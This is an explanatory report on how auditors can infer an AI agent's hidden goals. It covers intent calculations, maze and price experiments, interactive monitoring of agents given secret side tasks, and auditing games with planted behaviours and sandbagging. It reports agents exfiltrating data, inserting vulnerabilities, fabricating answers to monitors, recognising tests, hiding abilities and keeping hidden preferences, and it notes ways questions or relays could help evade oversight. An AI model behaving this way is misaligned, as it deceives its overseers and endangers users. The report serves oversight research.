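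The agent that repaired an export button also left the customer records in a public folder. The invented figures below give the probability that outsiders will be able to read those records.

| Situation | Lowest | Highest | Agent's own | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can write only to the public folder | 80% | 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| It can also use a private folder, but usually picks the public one | 0% | 90% | 81% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
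| It can also use a private folder, and usually picks that | 0% | 90% | 9% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the first situation the quotient is as high as it can be, but it means very little, because the records would probably have become public whatever the agent did. The analyst needs a comparison scenario in which the agent has a real choice. The second and third rows show two possible results of adding a private folder. An agent that still uses the public folder starts to look as if it intends to steal the records, though it may only be acting out of habit. An agent that switches to the private folder was probably using the public one only because it had no other.

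In Cano Córdoba's method, if the recorded case does not give a clear answer, software generates variations of it and repeats the calculation until the evidence supports one conclusion or the analyst stops. For a traffic collision, the variations might have the car approach more slowly or give it a better view of the pedestrian. If the car drives at the pedestrian even when it could easily stop, an accident becomes a much less likely explanation.

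An outside auditor would struggle to calculate any of this, because the formula requires the agent's whole policy and a log contains only the choices it made. The auditor can estimate the agent's own probability through reruns, given access to the same model and a realistic copy of its surroundings. If the agent leaks the records in 81 of 100 reruns, its probability of leaking them is about 81 per cent. The highest and lowest probabilities are also hard to calculate for an agent that can write its own tools.

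Even an accurate quotient would leave several questions about responsibility open. One is whether an outcome was an aim or a side effect, since several goals can fit the same behaviour. If putting the file in the public folder is also the quickest way to finish the repair, an agent that cares only about speed would have the same high quotient as a thief. To tell them apart, the analyst would need another scenario in which the private folder was quicker.

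The quotient also does not measure whether an agent was careful enough. The agent in the third row has a quotient of only 0.1, yet it exposes the records 9 per cent of the time, even though it could have avoided exposing them at all. Whether that is negligent depends on how much care could rightly be expected. An operator who gave the agent access to a public folder, or a developer who trained it to value speed above all else, may be more to blame than is apparent from the agent's individual choices. The calculation covers only the agent's policy, so it cannot divide responsibility among the agent, the operator and the developer.

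The result also depends on how the analyst describes the outcome and what the agent knew. When the captain of the Vincennes fired two missiles, he was doing nearly everything he could to destroy the approaching aircraft, so for that outcome his quotient would have been close to 1. But he believed he was defending his ship from a fighter, so he was not trying to kill 290 civilians. His responsibility depends on whether that belief was reasonable, given what his ship's system had recorded.

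## What questioning, testing and deeper access add

Anthropic learned more about its models' motives from reruns than from the original logs, because in a rerun it could change what the model saw. If the operator cooperates, an outside auditor can similarly change the agent's working environment so that different goals lead to different actions, put the agent in chosen situations, question it while it works, or examine the model that drives it. Each method generally needs more access than the one before.

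### Making goals separate early

In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) asked how to alter a layout so that people moving through it reveal their destinations as soon as possible. They measured a layout by its worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps someone can take while still following a shortest route to at least two destinations. A lower number is better for the observer.

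Their example is an airport hall with one entrance (S), a gate for domestic flights (D) and a gate for international flights (I). Passengers move one square at a time and never diagonally.

```
D  .  .  .  I
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  S  .  .
```

Each gate is six steps away, four forward and two to the side. A passenger who walks straight ahead for four steps is still on a shortest route to both gates, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. Suppose the airport puts a barrier directly in front of the entrance. Every passenger then has to start by stepping left or right, and no shortest route to the international gate starts with a step to the left, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0. Keren and colleagues accept only changes that keep every shortest route as short as before, and this one qualifies because both gates are still six steps away.

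This result depends on passengers never wasting a step. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, let them waste up to two. The worst-case distinctiveness of the open hall then rises to 6, and the single barrier doesn't reduce it, because a passenger can step around the barrier, return to the middle and carry on to the far wall. Bringing the number back to 0 needs three barriers. Even if everyone takes a shortest route, a passenger in the hall with one barrier can take a step before revealing anything when no sensor covers the squares beside the entrance.

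Shipping lanes and air corridors can hide a goal for a while or reveal it early. Ships bound for different ports share a lane, so an observer may have to wait for a junction to learn where one of them is going. But a ship that plans to meet another in open water has to leave the lane, which is easy to notice.

An AI agent that intends both to repair the login page and to steal the database password can finish the repair exactly as an honest agent would before starting the theft. The worst-case distinctiveness is therefore the length of the whole repair, and removing routes cannot reduce it below the length of the shortest honest repair. Giving the tests their own password still helps, because the agent must then take two suspicious actions to steal the real one, copying it and sending it out, and the auditor can react between them. When an agent may be pursuing two goals at once, the number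 of suspicious actions it must take before doing harm is a more useful measure than how early its goals can be told apart.

The same methods can also hide a goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) covers redesigns for "goal privacy", which keep an observer from telling goals apart. An operator could hide its agents' goals from an auditor by sending all their traffic through one relay, so that every connection appears to have the same destination.

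### Choosing the situations an agent meets

An auditor who can run the agent in a test environment can look for situations in which two candidate goals lead to different choices. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much this could reveal about an agent's reward function. Some ambiguity always remains, because two reward functions that differ only in their units, like prices in dollars and cents, produce the same behaviour everywhere. An experimenter can remove the rest, which arises because nobody has yet seen the agent in a situation that would distinguish the possibilities.

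Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which the agent always takes a shortest path to square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on one of those paths. A maze with different walls can show whether it values y. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, which shows roughly how the two values compare.

If the experimenter can build any environment at all, surprisingly few are enough. The method has two stages:

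1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of outcomes until its best and worst outcomes are clear.
2. Offer each remaining outcome for certain, against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent changes its choice.

For 1,000 possible outcomes, this takes about 20 environments to find the best and worst, and about 7 more to place the rest to within 1 per cent of the range between those two. However, the experimenter has to learn what the agent would do in all 1,000 situations in each environment, far more than a single log contains.

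An auditor could use a simpler version to find out whether preference or habit leads the purchasing agent to always choose Supplier X. The auditor would raise X's price in a test. An honest agent that picks the first name on the list only to break ties will switch as soon as X costs a penny more, while one that wants to enrich X may keep paying. If the most the agent would overpay is between £0 and £64, the auditor can find that amount to within £1 using six well-chosen tests.

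Most experimenters can change only part of an agent's surroundings. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could move the walls of a 100-square maze but change nothing else. With one maze, even the best method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points, when the most valuable square was worth 10. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible was an effective way to reduce the error.

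The mathematics assumes that the agent always acts optimally and values the same things in every environment. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. For example, an agent might overpay Supplier X because it misread the price. An agent that secretly favours X might refuse to overpay if it suspects that someone is checking.

### Agents that suspect a test

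An agent's suspicion that it is being tested is the main obstacle to learning about its goals from tests. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test for unwanted goals or behaviour. This makes good behaviour in a test much harder to interpret, although the figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

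Suppose an auditor stages 300 announcements that the company will replace its bug-fixing agent, and the agent behaves well every time. If suspecting a test doesn't change the agent's behaviour, these results limit its rate of misbehaviour to about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the worst case, the agent always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 per cent of the tests, only 12 of the 300 results show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and it could still misbehave in up to 22 per cent of such cases. The auditor would need about 7,500 tests to lower that limit to 1 per cent. An auditor who can't read the agent's reasoning also won't know which 12 results to count.

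Taylor writes that "evaluation gaming", in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, already threatens the validity of some audits. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether misbehaviour is meaningful evidence when a test is designed to tempt the model. A model may break a rule in a test because it thinks nobody real will suffer. Some of Anthropic's models may have attacked real companies because they made the same assumption.

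Taylor recommends tests that closely resemble real use. An auditor could copy a real job up to the point of interest and change one detail, such as a supplier's price. Logs of ordinary work have the advantage of needing no staging, though an agent may suspect it is being tested during real work too.

### Questioning an agent while it works

*Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor could learn more, or prevent harm, by asking agents about their actions. Five agents carried out ten tasks involving email, banking, travel and files, and in some runs they also had a secret second task. The main monitor, Claude Opus 4.7, knew what the user had asked for but not whether there was a secret task. After each tool call, it could ask a question or wait, but it could not block anything. In the comparison runs, agents received the same warning that they might be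 questioned, but nobody questioned them.

Questioning reduced the share of runs in which agents completed the secret task from 46.0 per cent to 20.7 per cent. Stock questions that didn't refer to the agent's actions had almost no effect, leaving the rate at 44.4 per cent. Across three monitors, questioning reduced completion by 12.7 percentage points when the monitor saw only the agent's actions, as an outsider would, and by 24.0 points when it also read the agent's reasoning.

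In a separate programming test, a monitor asked why an agent's new code skipped a security step. The agent admitted it was adding a vulnerability "as part of the secondary objective", and then repaired it. When agents had instructions to hide the secondary task, the share of first answers that disclosed it fell from about 30 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, but questioning still reduced completion of the task by 18 points.

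The evidence that questioning improves detection is weaker. After the runs, two other models rated how suspicious each agent was, based on its actions and any dialogue. With questioning, the chance that a judge would rate a random agent with a secret task as more suspicious than a random honest one rose from 69 to 85 per cent for one judge, and from 66 to 83 per cent for the other. Both improvements could be due to chance, since their 95 per cent confidence intervals include zero. There was no clear improvement when the judges also read the agents' reasoning.

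The agents' answers added no consistent evidence. Showing a judge the monitor's first question improved the judge's predictions more reliably than then adding the agent's reply, perhaps because the question pointed to the action that had looked odd at the time. When agents had permission to deceive the monitor, 27 to 30 per cent of the answers that the judges could assess contained a verifiable fabrication. The agents ignored about a quarter of the questions.

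The monitor also questioned 87.3 per cent of honest agents, about ten times each on average, so being questioned was almost no evidence against an agent. Honest agents' average score on the assigned task fell from 64.4 to 55.6 per cent, although this drop may be due to chance. A more selective version questioned 45.3 per cent of honest agents and still reduced completion of the secret task to 29.3 per cent. These figures don't include the judges' false-alarm rate at a particular threshold, so an auditor can't use them to calculate precision.

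Coastguards and air defence crews similarly question vessels and aircraft by radio. An answer gives them a stated destination to compare with the track, and the crew being questioned may change its plans once it knows somebody is watching. Silence is harder to interpret, because the question may not have been heard or may have been ignored for a harmless reason. The airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down could not hear most of the ship's warnings, and a software agent may ignore a question because it is busy with its task.

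Questions also show the agent what the monitor has noticed, and Shan and colleagues warn that an agent could use them to work out how to avoid suspicion. The monitor may ask about the wrong thing, too. In one run, an agent shared a file of private findings with an outsider, and the monitor's next question was about an unrelated payment. The outsider kept access to the file, and the judges gave the run suspicion scores of only 0.08 and 0.05 out of 1.

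An outside auditor needs the operator's permission to join an agent's work in this way, but counterparties can sometimes question the agent without it. For example, a supplier that receives an odd order can email the agent to ask why, then keep the reply so an auditor can compare it with what the agent does next.

### Kinds of access to the model

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

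- Black-box access lets an auditor write inputs for a system and study its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access covers the weights and activations, and lets the auditor retrain the model.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and used the system, such as training data, source code and the results of internal tests.

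By these definitions, an auditor who has only telemetry has less than black-box access, because other people chose the inputs.

Casper and colleagues argue that a black-box audit can easily miss rare failures, since nobody can try every input. The auditor also can't examine parts of the system separately, so a filter may hide what the model behind it would do. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access lets auditors search more efficiently for harmful behaviour, and retraining can bring out abilities that the model doesn't normally show.

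*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) agrees that some audits need more than black-box access, but treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. The paper emphasises that black-box auditing works on any kind of model and tests the system itself instead of relying on a description. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise a test.

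### Games with planted objectives

The best evidence on what access adds comes from auditing games, in which one group plants something in a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. This fits the argument for deeper access, but one team's failure isn't enough to determine how much access mattered.

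Later work used an AI investigator to repeat the exercise many more times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of flattering the user. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

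| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the best tool, a second model wrote many openings, and the model with the hidden behaviour continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. No tool that used the model's activations did as well overall. The tool for making models more honest made the investigator less successful, partly because the altered models often claimed faults they didn't have, which gave the investigator false leads.

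Some black-box tools can also uncover behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this through chat. When another tool had the model write the user's next message, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the investigator the clue it needed in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

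Success rates in real audits could be higher than these if the investigator is more capable, or lower if hidden goals that arise naturally are harder to find than planted ones. On the models hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat. The experiment didn't measure false alarms, because every model had something to find.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included honest models for this reason. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly in a test. One team trained two models to sandbag and gave three honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent 160 hours on the five models and could read their transcripts and activations but not retrain them. They correctly identified one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three honest models.

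The auditors then had 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models. Their score improved to two out of five, which is still worse than guessing. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full ability, but the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding ability. The game had only one team of auditors and too few models to provide reliable error rates, but it shows that people with direct access to a model can still raise many false alarms when the innocent models are designed to look suspicious.

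### How much access an audit should have

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. Higher levels require more access and let auditors rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Length | Access to the AI system | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with chain of thought | Any deliberate concealment |
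| 2 | Months | Some internals, samples of training and testing logs | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | All internals, training data and detailed logs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Even level 1 gives the auditor far more than external telemetry does. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

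The levels mainly describe how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor. They are a weaker guide to whether an audit would find a goal that the company doesn't know its model has. Level 3 includes thorough study of a model's internals, but tools for this were not the most successful in AuditBench, and Taylor describes them as promising but immature.

The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company could meet that deadline and let its auditors query one model for a few weeks, or give them lasting access to weights, training data and staff. These two levels of access would support very different conclusions about a hidden goal.
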